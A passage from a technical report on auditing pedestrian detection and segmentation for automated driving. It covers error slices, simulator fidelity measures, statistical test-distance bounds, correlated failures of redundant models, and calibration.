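For SETR, all five of the top-ranked slices involve dark skin, and dark skin alone has a corrected error of 5.9%. This would be a serious finding if the tags were reliable, but only 55% of the Cityscapes crops that CLIP tagged as dark-skinned were tagged correctly. The published figures imply an error rate of a little under 4% before correction, which is still more than twice the average and, with about a thousand people in the slice, unlikely to be chance. But CLIP may have tagged people in shadow as dark-skinned, and SETR may miss people in shadow, which would be the coincidence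 in the last column of the table above. SETR's average error is also probably lower than it would be on new images, since most of the 3,475 test images come from the Cityscapes training set.

The Faster R-CNN result is weaker. All five top slices contain the tag "not blurry", which is odd because sharp pedestrians should be easier to find. On BDD100K, this tag was right only 48% of the time and its opposite 71%, so the correction divides the observed gap by 0.48 + 0.71 − 1 = 0.19, magnifying it about fivefold. The observed rates seem to have been roughly 7% for crops tagged as sharp and 5% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance.

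The 100% for Panoptic-FCN also comes from the correction. The listed gap to the average is 46 points, and adding it to the average of 64% gives 110%, so the software must have capped the result at 100%. Children and young people may still be a weakness of this model, but a developer should have people check the tags in that slice before acting on the figure, because the tag "young" was correct only 42% of the time on the railway images.

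### Slices found by clustering

Other methods don't need a list of dimensions. They represent each image as a point in a network's feature space, look for groups of nearby points with many errors, and leave the groups to be named afterwards. Gannamaneni and colleagues ran three of these methods on the portrait classifier.

DOMINO's first slice held 11,726 images and 64% of all the classifier's mistakes, with descriptions such as "a photo of the vocalist person", which gives a developer little to work with. Spotlight found a slice of 4,050 images with an error rate of 92%, but it supplies no description, and people who looked at samples couldn't tell what the images had in common. SVM-FD described its slice as people wearing hats, which was correct but left out the other attributes that made the errors worse when combined with hats.

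Clustering could still group people pushing bicycles without anyone having listed them, which the tagging method can't do. It would be reasonable to cluster the errors first, then have a person look for patterns and add any plausible ones as new dimensions for the tagged search. The comparison used portraits, so it is weak evidence about which method would work best on pedestrians in traffic.

### Small slices and many comparisons

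Searching many slices produces false weaknesses even if the tags are perfect. Suppose a model has a 6% chance of missing each pedestrian in every slice, so it has no systematic weakness. A slice of 100 people has about a 15% chance of containing 9 or more misses. That is at least one and a half times the average, the cutoff Gannamaneni and colleagues used for the two public road models. Among 162 such slices, about 24 would look weak by chance. With 1,000 people in each slice, false weaknesses would be very rare.

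Slices also overlap. "Dark clothing", "dark clothing and adult" and "dark clothing and male" share most of their members, so one group of pedestrians on which a model happens to perform poorly can appear as several findings. SETR's five slices are best read as one finding about dark skin, with variations.

The simplest safeguard is to split the images before searching, keeping whole cities or drives together so that the same pedestrian can't appear in both parts. The auditor searches one part, writes down the few worst slices, and measures only those slices in the other part. A slice of 20 people may be too small to confirm this way, which is a reason to collect more images. If the model misses nobody in a slice, the auditor needs a statistical bound on the miss rate instead.

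### RISC and the slices nobody tested

Slice discovery can't reveal a weakness at night if the test set has no night images. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) addresses this with Risk-Informed Slice Coverage, a protocol from the Volkswagen software company CARIAD. It starts from known hazards and measures how well the test data cover them.

First, a language model proposes hazardous conditions, and engineers remove those they can't use. Hüger asked GPT-5.5 Thinking for 15 to 25 conditions for pedestrian detection in German cities and kept six. Each becomes a rule that software can apply cheaply, such as a dark image for night, or a person's box close to a vehicle's box for occlusion. Each also gets a weight $w_i$, based on how severe a miss would be, how common the condition is, how hard detection is, and how likely people are to trust the system too much. The risk score of an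 image is the sum of the weights of the conditions present:

$$r(x)=\sum_i w_i\,z_i(x)$$

where $z_i(x)$ is 1 if condition $i$ applies and 0 otherwise. (An optional term adds uncertainty.) An image with occlusion, a small pedestrian and a crowd scores 0.23 + 0.15 + 0.08 = 0.46. The auditor examines the images with the highest scores, then reports the results along with a statement of which conditions remain poorly covered.

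Hüger tried this on 1,000 images from the Zenseact Open Dataset with YOLOv8n, a small object detector, and a budget of 200 images.

| Condition | Weight | Share of all images | Share of 200 random images | Share of the 200 riskiest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occlusion by a vehicle | 0.23 | 12.2% | 15.0% | 61.0% |
| Night or low light | 0.19 | 0.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Small or distant pedestrian | 0.15 | 24.9% | 23.5% | 83.0% |
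| Glare | 0.11 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Crowd | 0.08 | 2.6% | 2.0% | 12.5% |
| Motion blur | 0.05 | 10.0% | 9.5% | 10.5% |

Of the riskiest images, 98.5% contained a missed pedestrian in a risky condition, compared with 34.0% of the random ones. Most of this gain follows from the definition, because an image counts only if its risk score is above zero. Since 634 of the 1,000 images scored zero, random sampling could be expected to reach only about 37%. It reached 34%, so roughly 93% of the risky images in the random sample contained a miss. Drawing 200 images at random from the risky ones would therefore have done almost as well as ranking them, so the weights remain largely untested.

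The detector was also very weak. It missed 95.5% of pedestrians in the random set and 87.3% in the risky set, so almost any image with people in it contained a miss. The detector also supplied some of the tags, so if it misses a distant pedestrian completely, the image may get no "small pedestrian" tag and drop out of the audit.

The coverage table is more useful than the headline result because an auditor can see from it that the test provides almost no evidence about night driving, which an average score would have hidden. The whole collection had two night images and three with glare. The ranking chose none of the glare images because an image with only glare scores lower than one with a small pedestrian. Hüger suggests minimum quotas for each condition.

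### Results in fog, at night, in rain and in snow

The Cityscapes team left bad weather out of its dataset, so researchers test models trained on it with ACDC, a dataset of street images taken at night and in fog, rain and snow. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (2026), a survey from July, has a table of mean IoU by condition for SegFormer-B5, a transformer trained on Cityscapes, and for methods that keep adjusting the model to the images it receives.

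| Model | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SegFormer-B5, unchanged | 69.2 | 40.3 | 59.8 | 57.5 | 56.7 |
| With TENT | 67.8 | 37.5 | 57.2 | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| With SVDP | 72.8 | 44.2 | 64.5 | 62.0 | 60.9 |

Night is by far the worst condition, and adaptation improves results there by only about four points. TENT makes the model worse because it adjusts a type of layer that SegFormer doesn't have. Hybrid-TTA has the best adaptation result in the survey, a mean of 62.2%. A developer who wanted to use any of these methods in a car would also have to address the UN framework's assumption that the vehicle does no online learning that changes its driving.

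Smaller models do worse. In *Semantic Prism* (2026), models trained on Cityscapes and applied unchanged to 406 ACDC images scored between about 46% and 50%. Their confidence differed from their accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points on average.

Training on bad-weather images before release helps much more. *Heuristic Self-Paced Learning for Domain Adaptive Semantic Segmentation under Adverse Conditions* (2026) reports a top score of 72.9% over all four conditions, for a model adapted from Cityscapes to ACDC. But night stays difficult even with labelled examples. The models in *LiDSeg* (2026), trained on all four ACDC conditions together, reached only 54.9% to 56.0% at night. The paper's explanation is that fog, rain and snow scatter and weaken light in a similar way across the colour channels, so one adjustment can serve all three, while night images need something else.

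All of these scores are averages over 19 classes, so a night score of 40% could reflect confusion between dark sky and dark trees more than missed people. The auditor still has to count missed pedestrians by braking zone and examine the conditions in combination with other properties. For example, the woman killed in Tempe was pushing a bicycle at night, and none of these scores isolates that combination.

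### Changing one thing in an image

A weak slice shows only a correlation between a property and the model's errors. If a model misses many people with bicycles, the bicycles may cause the errors, or these people may cross in darker places than others do. Counterfactual test images settle this by changing only one property, for example by showing the same person on the same street in the same light, with and without the bicycle.

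Suppose an auditor makes 200 such pairs. In most pairs the model detects the walker in both images, and in some it misses the walker in both, so these pairs don't help show whether the bicycle matters. In 30 pairs the model misses the walker only when the bicycle is present, and in 6 only when the bicycle is absent. If the bicycle had no effect, these 36 pairs would split about evenly, and a split of 30 to 6 would be very unlikely. The auditor should also use the same editing tool to remove something irrelevant, such as a litter bin. If that also changes the label, the model is responding to traces left by the tool.

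Some researchers use image generators to create test images for chosen combinations of properties, including rare ones. Gannamaneni and colleagues warn that generated images can introduce biases because they differ from camera images. A simulator gives the auditor more control, since it allows every property to be set exactly and produces correct tags automatically. *Semantic Concept Testing in Autonomous Driving by Extraction of Object-Level Annotations* (2021) describes an add-on for the driving simulator CARLA that records properties such as each pedestrian's age, gender and shirt colour. In tests of DeepLabV3+, the groups that were rare in the data did not always match those on which the model did badly, so counting training images cannot replace measuring errors.

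### Comparing what drives the output in real and simulated images

A simulated test is evidence about the road only if the model treats simulated images like real ones. The ISO specification for virtual test environments covers the qualification of simulators in general, but a developer also needs to know whether a particular network relies on the same parts of the scene in both kinds of image. *Quantifying and Bridging the Fidelity Gap* (2025) proposed a measure called Decisive Feature Fidelity (DFF), which compares heatmaps from matched real and synthetic images. A developer can't tell from a difference between heatmaps what to fix in the simulator, so *C-DFF* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026) uses a segmentation model to name the scene elements involved.

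Their method first searches for a slightly altered image $x'$ that moves the tested network's output $s$ towards a chosen target:

$$\min_{x'}\;\big(s(x')-s_{\text{target}}\big)^2+w\,\text{mean}|x'-x|+\lambda\,\text{TV}(x')$$

The second term keeps the change small, and the third, total variation, keeps it smooth. The size of the change at each pixel forms a heatmap. Mask2Former then labels the original image with the 19 Cityscapes classes, and software reduces both maps to a 16 × 16 grid. The importance $c_k$ of class $k$ is the average heatmap value over the cells with that label. C-DFF is the mean squared difference in importance between the real image $x_r$ and its synthetic counterpart $x_s$:

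$$\text{C-DFF}=\frac{1}{19}\sum_{k=1}^{19}\big(c_k(x_s)-c_k(x_r)\big)^2$$

For example, if road has an importance of 0.02 in the real image and 0.03 in the synthetic one, and nothing else changes, C-DFF is 0.0001/19, or about 0.000005. The concept shift for road is +0.01, which means that road matters more in the synthetic image.

The researchers used 2,126 matched pairs from KITTI, a set of real driving images, and Virtual KITTI 2, which recreates the same drives with computer graphics. They tested a steering-angle prediction network and two parts of the multi-task network YOLOP, one that segments the drivable area and one that segments lane lines. The table lists the three largest average gains and losses in importance. It gives sizes for all the gains but only for the steering network's losses.

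| Tested system | Matters more in synthetic images | Matters less in synthetic images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | Terrain (+0.0097), wall (+0.0094), sky (+0.0076) | Traffic sign (−0.0090), truck (−0.0062), building (−0.0048) |
| Drivable area | Car (+0.0030), pole (+0.0030), wall (+0.0025) | Building, fence, truck |
| Lane lines | Wall (+0.0020), sky (+0.0018), pole (+0.0007) | Terrain, fence, traffic sign |

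A steering network could plausibly give more weight to sky and less to traffic signs in simulation, a problem the simulator's developers could investigate. But the steering figures are the least reliable. In a check of 50 synthetic images, the typical search for an altered image stopped about 0.40 from its target, five times the tolerance of 0.08. The searches for the two YOLOP systems ended well within that tolerance.

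For the drivable area, the mean C-DFF on the two drives held back for testing was 0.000125, which corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.011 per class within a pair. The largest average gain is 0.003, so the differences within pairs mostly cancel out and the concept shifts show a weak tendency.

Safaei and colleagues also report pass rates. They set the pass mark for each system at the 90th percentile of its own C-DFF scores on three other drives.

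| Tested system | Pass mark | 90th percentile on the two test drives | Pairs that pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steering | 0.000406 | 0.000436 | Just under 90% |
| Drivable area | 0.000399 | 0.000167 | 97.0% |
| Lane lines | 0.0000440 | 0.0000453 | Just under 90% |

These rates show that the test drives resembled the earlier ones, but they can't show that the simulator is good, because a simulator that distorted every image equally badly would also pass about 90% of the time. In the drivable-area test, the network's masks on real and synthetic images had an average IoU of only 0.45, so anyone comparing outputs would already have noticed a problem.

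The method would also struggle with the person pushing the bicycle. One grid cell covers about 78 × 24 pixels of a KITTI image, so a distant pedestrian may not get a cell. If Mask2Former mislabels the walker as a rider in only one of the two images, C-DFF records a shift in what the tested network relies on, even though only the labels differ. The researchers checked Mask2Former against true labels on some synthetic images but had no true labels for the real ones.

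### The November 2026 follow-up

*Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception* (Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports a stricter evaluation by much the same group. They used ten image generators to produce synthetic counterparts of 96 KITTI images, then tested the same three systems, for a total of 2,880 evaluations. In 426 of them, or 14.8%, the synthetic image ranked high for similarity in appearance and output, but the evidence behind the output differed strongly. Ordinary checks would miss these cases. The figure would be 13.5% if the two rankings were unrelated, so the main result is that similar outputs are almost no indication of similar evidence.

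They also tested whether the heatmap comparison detects a known difference. They retrained one copy of the steering network to read a small patch planted in the corner of the image, and another to ignore the patch and use the road. On 60 new images, the two copies matched the original network's steering equally well. The heatmaps of the patch-reading copy concentrated on the patch 3.5 times as much as chance would predict, and its DFF from the original was about twice that of the road-reading copy. This is good evidence that the comparison works for the steering network, but a similar experiment failed for the two YOLOP systems, which are the ones that segment.

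Replacing the search for altered images with a plain gradient changed the scores considerably. The two methods ranked the drivable-area cases similarly, with a correlation of 0.87, but the correlations for steering and lane lines were only 0.13 and 0.11. For those two systems, the score depends more on the choice of explanation method than on the simulated image. The shifts also varied with the source of the images. Poles gained importance for both YOLOP systems in the computer graphics of Virtual KITTI 2, but lost importance on average in the generated images.

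In an earlier attempt, training a generator to reduce DFF had seemed to improve it. In the new evaluation, no generator trained this way did significantly better than the ordinary one, although 96 pairs may have been too few to detect a modest improvement.

Safaei and colleagues recommend using a high score as a reason to inspect a simulated test or leave it out of the evidence, but not using a low score to show that the test transfers to the road. The check takes about a second per image and system on one graphics card, so a developer could run it on every simulated image of a person with a bicycle and inspect the few dozen with the highest scores by hand.

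## How much testing can show about rare failures

Suppose a model finds all 300 people pushing bicycles in a test set. Its true miss rate could still be above zero, because a model that misses one such person in 200 would find all 300 about 22% of the time. The auditor therefore has to work out how high the miss rate could be, given a test with no misses.

### The zero-failure bound

If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then the chance of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To show with confidence $1-\alpha$ that the failure rate is below $p$, the test must be long enough that a system with rate $p$ would pass with a probability of at most $\alpha$:

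$$(1-p)^n\le\alpha\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{-\ln\alpha}{p}$$

The approximation works because $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. At 95% confidence, $-\ln\alpha$ is about 3, so the test needs roughly $3/p$ trials without a failure. The 300 people with bicycles support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%. Showing that a system meets Pai's target of at most 2 unreported signs in 10,000 occasions would take 15,000 occasions without a failure. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about $4.7/p$ trials, and two raise it to about $6.3/p$.

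The 95% describes the test rather than the system, and means that a system with a failure rate of $p$ or worse would pass at most one time in twenty. The bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble the driving the car will do. A video with 300 frames of the same pedestrian is closer to one independent trial than to 300.

### From road deaths to labelled frames

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, apply this bound to German traffic. In 2019, 3,046 people died on German roads, about one for every 250 million kilometres driven. In their best case, the automated car has to be ten times safer than that, and perception errors may cause half of the remaining deaths. The tolerated rate is then

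$$p_{\text{tol}}=\frac{1}{250{,}000{,}000}\times\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{1}{2}=2\times10^{-10}\text{ per km}$$

and $3/p_{\text{tol}}$ is 15 billion kilometres. With one labelled frame every 10 metres, the test needs 1.5 trillion frames. At five minutes of labelling per frame and the German minimum wage, this costs about €1.16 trillion, or a third of Germany's economic output that year.

An annotator can draw boxes on a frame in five minutes. Labelling a frame for a segmentation model takes 90 minutes, and at that rate the labelling would cost about €21 trillion in the best case.

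The total depends far more on the assumptions about safety and data than on the statistics:

| Assumption | Best case | Worst case | Effect on frames |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance per human-caused death | 250 million km | 2.5 billion km | × 10 |
| Distance between labelled frames | 10 m | 1 m | × 10 |
| Confidence | 95% | 99.99% | × 3 |
| Required improvement on human drivers | 10 times | 100 times | × 10 |
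| Perception's share of tolerated deaths | 1/2 | 1/10 | × 5 |
| Frames needed | 1.5 trillion | 23,000 trillion | × 15,000 |

Gottschalk and colleagues call most of these values ad hoc and ask for research and public debate on them. If the car only had to match human drivers, and the whole risk allowance went to perception, 75 billion frames would be enough, and labeling them with bounding boxes would cost about €58 billion. Counting injuries instead of deaths would cut the number of frames needed by a factor of roughly 100.

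A more basic problem with the estimate is that a labelled frame can show that the model missed someone, but not whether the miss would have killed them. Salay and colleagues therefore count only hazardous misperceptions in their safety argument. If every missed pedestrian counted as a failure, no current model would process 1.5 trillion frames without one. Counting only fatal misses would require someone to judge each miss using a model of the tracker, the brakes and the pedestrian's path. The estimate is best understood as an indication of scale.

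A developer can avoid the labelling by driving the car and counting deaths. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, calculated that the car would have to go 275 million miles (443 million kilometres) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

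The two estimates agree quite well. Without the extra factor of 20 for improved safety and perception's share, the German figure is 750 million kilometres, and the remaining difference reflects the lower death rate on German roads. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 people would die.

The 12.5-year estimate no longer looks like a practical obstacle. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles at the time of the estimate, and Waymo now reports more than 200 million, though over many software versions.

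### Two models instead of one

Redundancy could make the test much shorter. Suppose two models look for pedestrians and the car brakes if either finds one. If each model fails with probability $p$ per kilometre and their failures are independent, both fail together with probability $p^2$. Each model may then fail at a rate of $\sqrt{2\times10^{-10}}$ per kilometre, or once in about 71,000 kilometres.

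Gottschalk and colleagues test each model at 97.5% confidence, so that both claims hold together at 95%. This takes about 261,000 kilometres per model and 522,000 in total, which is 28,700 times less than 15 billion kilometres. Labelling the 52 million frames with boxes would cost about €40 million. The drawback is that the car ghost-brakes more often, because it reacts to either model's false alarms.

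The factor of 28,700 depends on treating each kilometre as one trial, so that two failures in the same kilometre count as a joint failure. With 10-metre trials, the saving would be ten times larger. A developer therefore has to justify the trial length as well as the assumption of independence.

Correlated failures change the result completely. Let $F_1$ and $F_2$ equal 1 when the respective model fails and 0 otherwise. Each has a variance of $p(1-p)$, so a correlation of $\rho$ means a covariance of $\rho\,p(1-p)$. The probability of a joint failure is the covariance plus the product of the two failure rates:

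$$P(\text{both fail})=p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

When $p$ is small, the second term is much larger than the first unless $\rho$ is also tiny. At $\rho=0.6$, the models fail together at a rate of about $0.6p$, so each model may fail only 1.7 times as often as the whole system.

The table applies this formula to the tolerated rate of $2\times10^{-10}$, with separate test drives for each model. Gottschalk and colleagues published the results for correlations of 0 and 0.01. The other two rows are new calculations with the same method.

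| Correlation | Allowed failure rate per model, per km | Total test distance | Compared with testing the system directly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.52 million km | 28,700 times less |
| 0.01 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 369 million km | 41 times less |
| 0.25 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 9.2 billion km | 1.6 times less |
| 0.6 | 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 22 billion km | 1.5 times more |

Testing the two models separately takes longer than testing the system as a whole if the correlation is above about 0.4. Testing both on the same drives would halve the total distance, but at a correlation of 0.6 it would still be 11 billion kilometres.

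### Measured correlations

The value of 0.6 comes from small image classifiers. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of networks to recognise handwritten letters or everyday objects in tiny pictures. The correlation between their errors was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks had the same training data, and 0.57 to 0.66 when they had different data. Changing the architecture had almost no effect on the correlation.

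Training the networks to make different mistakes brought the correlation for letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%. Networks that saw three-dimensional digits from different angles had a correlation of about 0.25. These results are a good reason not to assume that networks' errors are independent, but they don't show what the correlation would be for street scenes.

For street-scene segmentation, the evidence is only visual. *Trusting Semantic Segmentation Networks* (Some and Namboodiri, 2024) compared three quite different networks on Cityscapes and found that they mislabelled pixels in similar regions. Many of these errors lay along object edges, where a planner can often tolerate them, so the overlap is weak evidence about missed pedestrians.

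Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*, did measure correlations for segmentation, but on medical images. They compared each model's score image by image. Models that shared an encoder, or used closely related ones, had average correlations of 0.87 to 0.96, while other pairs had averages of 0.23 to 0.68. They also estimated how many independent models a group of $M$ models is worth:

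$$M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho_{\text{fail}}}$$

Here $\rho_{\text{fail}}$ is the average correlation between the models' failures. Groups of four different encoders were equivalent to only 1.6 to 2.9 independent models. Failures were common in this study because it counted roughly the worst third of scores as failures. The result still matters for driving, because two street-scene models adapted from the same foundation model also share an encoder, and buying them from different suppliers would not make them independent.

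Different sensors seem more promising than different networks. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only object detector on 187,544 labelled objects from the nuScenes driving dataset and reported the percentages of objects that both, one or neither found. The correlations below follow from those percentages.

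| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both, if independent | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |
| Bicycles | 64.5% | 60.2% | 46.0% | 38.8% | 0.31 |
| Up to 10 m away | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| More than 50 m away | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |

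Adding lidar to the camera cuts the share of pedestrians missed from 58% to 37%. But even a correlation of 0.16 would require about 6 billion kilometres of testing. The miss rates are high partly because the detectors also had to locate each object fairly accurately. The study covers detection, not segmentation. It also includes no radar, so the correlation across all three sensors is unknown.

Some causes of failure affect several sensors at once. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that strong light can overexpose a camera and saturate a lidar at the same time. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes software faults, such as frozen or delayed frames, which corrupt the data before the system combines it. But radar can still measure distance when sunlight overexposes the camera.

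A developer also cannot simply measure the correlation and put it in the formula. These measurements all concern failures that happen in a large share of cases, and the correlation could be very different for failures that happen once in 71,000 kilometres. Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving a low enough correlation takes about as much data as the direct test. To show that joint failures are rarer than $2\times10^{-10}$ per kilometre, a developer has to look for them over billions of kilometres.

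Explanations are useful here mainly for finding shared weaknesses. If changing the images shows that both models recognise a cyclist only when a wheel is visible, the developer has a specific reason to doubt that the models fail independently. Different heatmaps don't establish independence, because darkness can make both models fail even if they rely on different parts of the body.

### Testing hard scenes more often

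Importance sampling concentrates the test on difficult scenes and then corrects for how rarely they occur. If scene $x$ has probability $f(x)$ on the road and $q(x)$ in the test, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}I(x_i)\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

where $I(x_i)$ is 1 if the model fails on scene $x_i$ and 0 otherwise. Suppose that one pedestrian encounter in 10,000 involves someone pushing a bicycle at night. If the model passes 3,000 such encounters, its failure rate on them is below 0.1% at 95% confidence. They then contribute at most one failure per 10 million encounters of all kinds. Random sampling would need about 30 million encounters to include as many of these cases.

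The developer has to defend the figure of one in 10,000, because if people push bicycles at night five times as often as that, the risk is five times as high. The result also covers only this kind of scene, so the developer needs separate evidence for the other 9,999 encounters.

Explanations of the model can help choose which scenes to test, for instance by suggesting that it may fail when wheels appear beside legs. A poor suggestion wastes tests but doesn't bias the estimate, as long as the scenes are weighted correctly and every relevant kind of scene can still appear. Explanations of the model cannot show how often these scenes occur on the road.

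Concentrating tests on chosen scenes isn't always more efficient than ordinary driving. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, consider a fault confined to one of $n$ categories of scene. Splitting the tests equally between categories is better at finding the fault if that category makes up much less than $1/n$ of real traffic, but worse if it makes up much more.

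Most hard scenes come from simulators, so testing on them also assumes that failure rates in simulation are close to those on the road. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, a car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). They estimate an 83% chance that the two true rates are within two percentage points of each other, short of the 95% they require. This check works because near misses are common. For very rare failures, the road sample would probably contain none, so a simulator that wrongly never produced a failure would seem to match it.

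### Counting evidence from before the test

Bayesian methods combine test results with the assessor's earlier beliefs, called the prior. The prior can strongly affect the result when the test contains no failures, so *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses a conservative version. The assessor states only a probability $\theta$ that the system already meets an ambitious target $\epsilon$. The method uses the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

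For a test without failures, their result implies that reaching confidence $c$ in a failure rate below $p$ takes about

$$n\approx\frac{1}{p-\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}\right)$$

miles. Let $p$ be the US death rate and $\epsilon$ a rate one hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% sure beforehand that the car meets the lower rate needs 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million. One who is only 10% sure needs 476 million. According to the formula, an assessor who is already 95% sure needs no driving at all, so the debate moves from the test to the reasons for the prior.

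One death during testing can remove the advantage. The assessor with 90% prior confidence would then need 3.88 billion miles to support a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for a standard Bayesian calculation that starts from a uniform prior.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues suggest basing the prior on simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means, and on the record of similar systems that passed the same checks. Explanations of a segmentation model don't yet have such a record. A developer can show that the model no longer depends on one known shortcut, which justifies somewhat more confidence. But to put a number on that confidence, such as "90% sure", someone would need to know how often models with similar explanations later proved safe.

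Test records also need enough detail to show whether the software raised a false alarm or missed a danger. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) finds that failure logs without this detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them conservatively.

### Extrapolating from near misses

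Near misses are far more common than crashes, so a developer can record how close each one came to a collision and extrapolate. Extreme-value theory provides a standard formula for this. Among encounters that pass some danger threshold, the share that go further beyond it by at least $y$ is approximately

$$P(Y>y)=\left(1+\frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\xi$ determines how quickly extreme cases become rarer. Suppose a collision lies at $y=10\sigma$. With $\xi=0.2$, about one near miss in 243 ends in a collision. As $\xi$ approaches 0, the figure falls to one in 22,000, and at $\xi=-0.1$ collisions never happen. Fifty near misses would not reliably distinguish between these values.

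The extrapolation also assumes that the same process produces near misses and collisions. This is plausible if the model detects pedestrians slightly late and the safety margin shrinks gradually. The assumption fails if the model sometimes doesn't detect a person at all, because near misses involving people it did detect contain no information about that failure. Developers could use explanations, followed by tests on edited images, to check whether the model's errors in near misses and in known crashes have the same cause. These checks could expose a false assumption, but they can't determine $\xi$.

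A simpler approach is to count a surrogate, a more frequent event that stands in for the rare one. Kalra and Paddock give a US rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a test for injuries needs only about 4 million miles without one. To draw a conclusion about deaths, however, the developer has to assume a ratio between injuries and deaths. The ratio for human drivers may not apply to an automated car, which could avoid most minor collisions in slow traffic and still hit a pedestrian at full speed.

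Disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the system, are even less suitable. Zhao, Salako and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions on a falling disengagement rate. A missed pedestrian in the braking zone is closer to the harm, but the developer still has to know how often such a miss leads to a collision, and an explanation of the miss doesn't provide that number.

### When the software or the roads change

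All of this evidence applies to the software version the developer tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires tests supporting a reliability claim to use the same version. Retraining can remove one weakness and create another, so the assessor needs a reason to carry over the old results.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues calculate how much more test driving is needed when there is doubt about the new version. In their example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough to support the claim that it is at least as safe as human drivers.

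| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Additional miles without a death |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor starts with less specific knowledge of the new version. The assessor was 90% sure that the old version met the ambitious target. The new version has only an 80% chance of being no worse than the old one, and the conservative method assumes the least favourable case for the rest.

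Explanations can help to reject the claim that a new model is no worse than the old one. If the old model recognised cyclists by their posture and the new one recognises them only when a wheel is visible, the old test results for cyclists lose much of their value. Similar explanations for both models are weaker evidence for the claim, because they cover only a limited number of images.

The same calculation applies when a company takes an unchanged car to a new city. The failure rate can rise there even if the model performs as before in each kind of scene. Suppose it misses 5% of people pushing bicycles and 0.1% of all other pedestrians. If people pushing bicycles make up 1% of pedestrians, the overall miss rate is about 0.15%. In a city where they make up 5%, it is about 0.35%. A developer can calculate the new rate without testing again only if it kept separate results for each group.

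Roadworks, new roads and seasons change the mix in the same way. One response is to release the car in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe work by Bishop and colleagues in which evidence from one stage supports a prediction about a limited amount of further driving. A small fleet goes first, and its safe operation justifies a larger one. This limits the harm if the prediction is wrong, but the first stage still exposes people on the road to a risk that earlier tests could not rule out.

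## Detecting unknown objects and doubtful labels while driving

Even after extensive testing, a car can meet something the tests didn't include, such as a mattress that has fallen off a lorry. A runtime monitor is a component that checks during driving whether a model's output is trustworthy. For segmentation, it has to detect objects that belong to none of the model's classes, which is called anomaly segmentation. It also has to detect doubtful labels on familiar objects. A person pushing a bicycle requires this second check, because person and bicycle are both known classes.

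### Why a fallen load gets a familiar label

None of the 19 Cityscapes classes stands for "something else", so every pixel on the mattress gets a familiar label.

The label can also come with high confidence, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Suppose a pixel on a real car scores 12 for car and 7 for truck, while a pixel on the mattress scores 2 for car and −3 for truck. All other scores are far lower. Both pixels get a softmax value of 0.993 for car, since both gaps are 5. Softmax discards the fact that the mattress pixel's raw score for car is much lower. A value of 0.993 means that car fits far better than the other 18 classes, but the fit may still be poor.

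### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *U-SEG*, give the example that predictions with a confidence of 70% should be correct 70% of the time. The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). An evaluator sorts $N$ pixels into groups of similar confidence, and for each group $b$ of $n_b$ pixels compares average confidence with accuracy:

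$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Suppose a model labels 1,000 pixels. For 800 of them, its average confidence is 0.95 and 720 labels (90%) are right. For the other 200, its average confidence is 0.60 and 100 labels (50%) are right. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06, and the model is overconfident in both groups.

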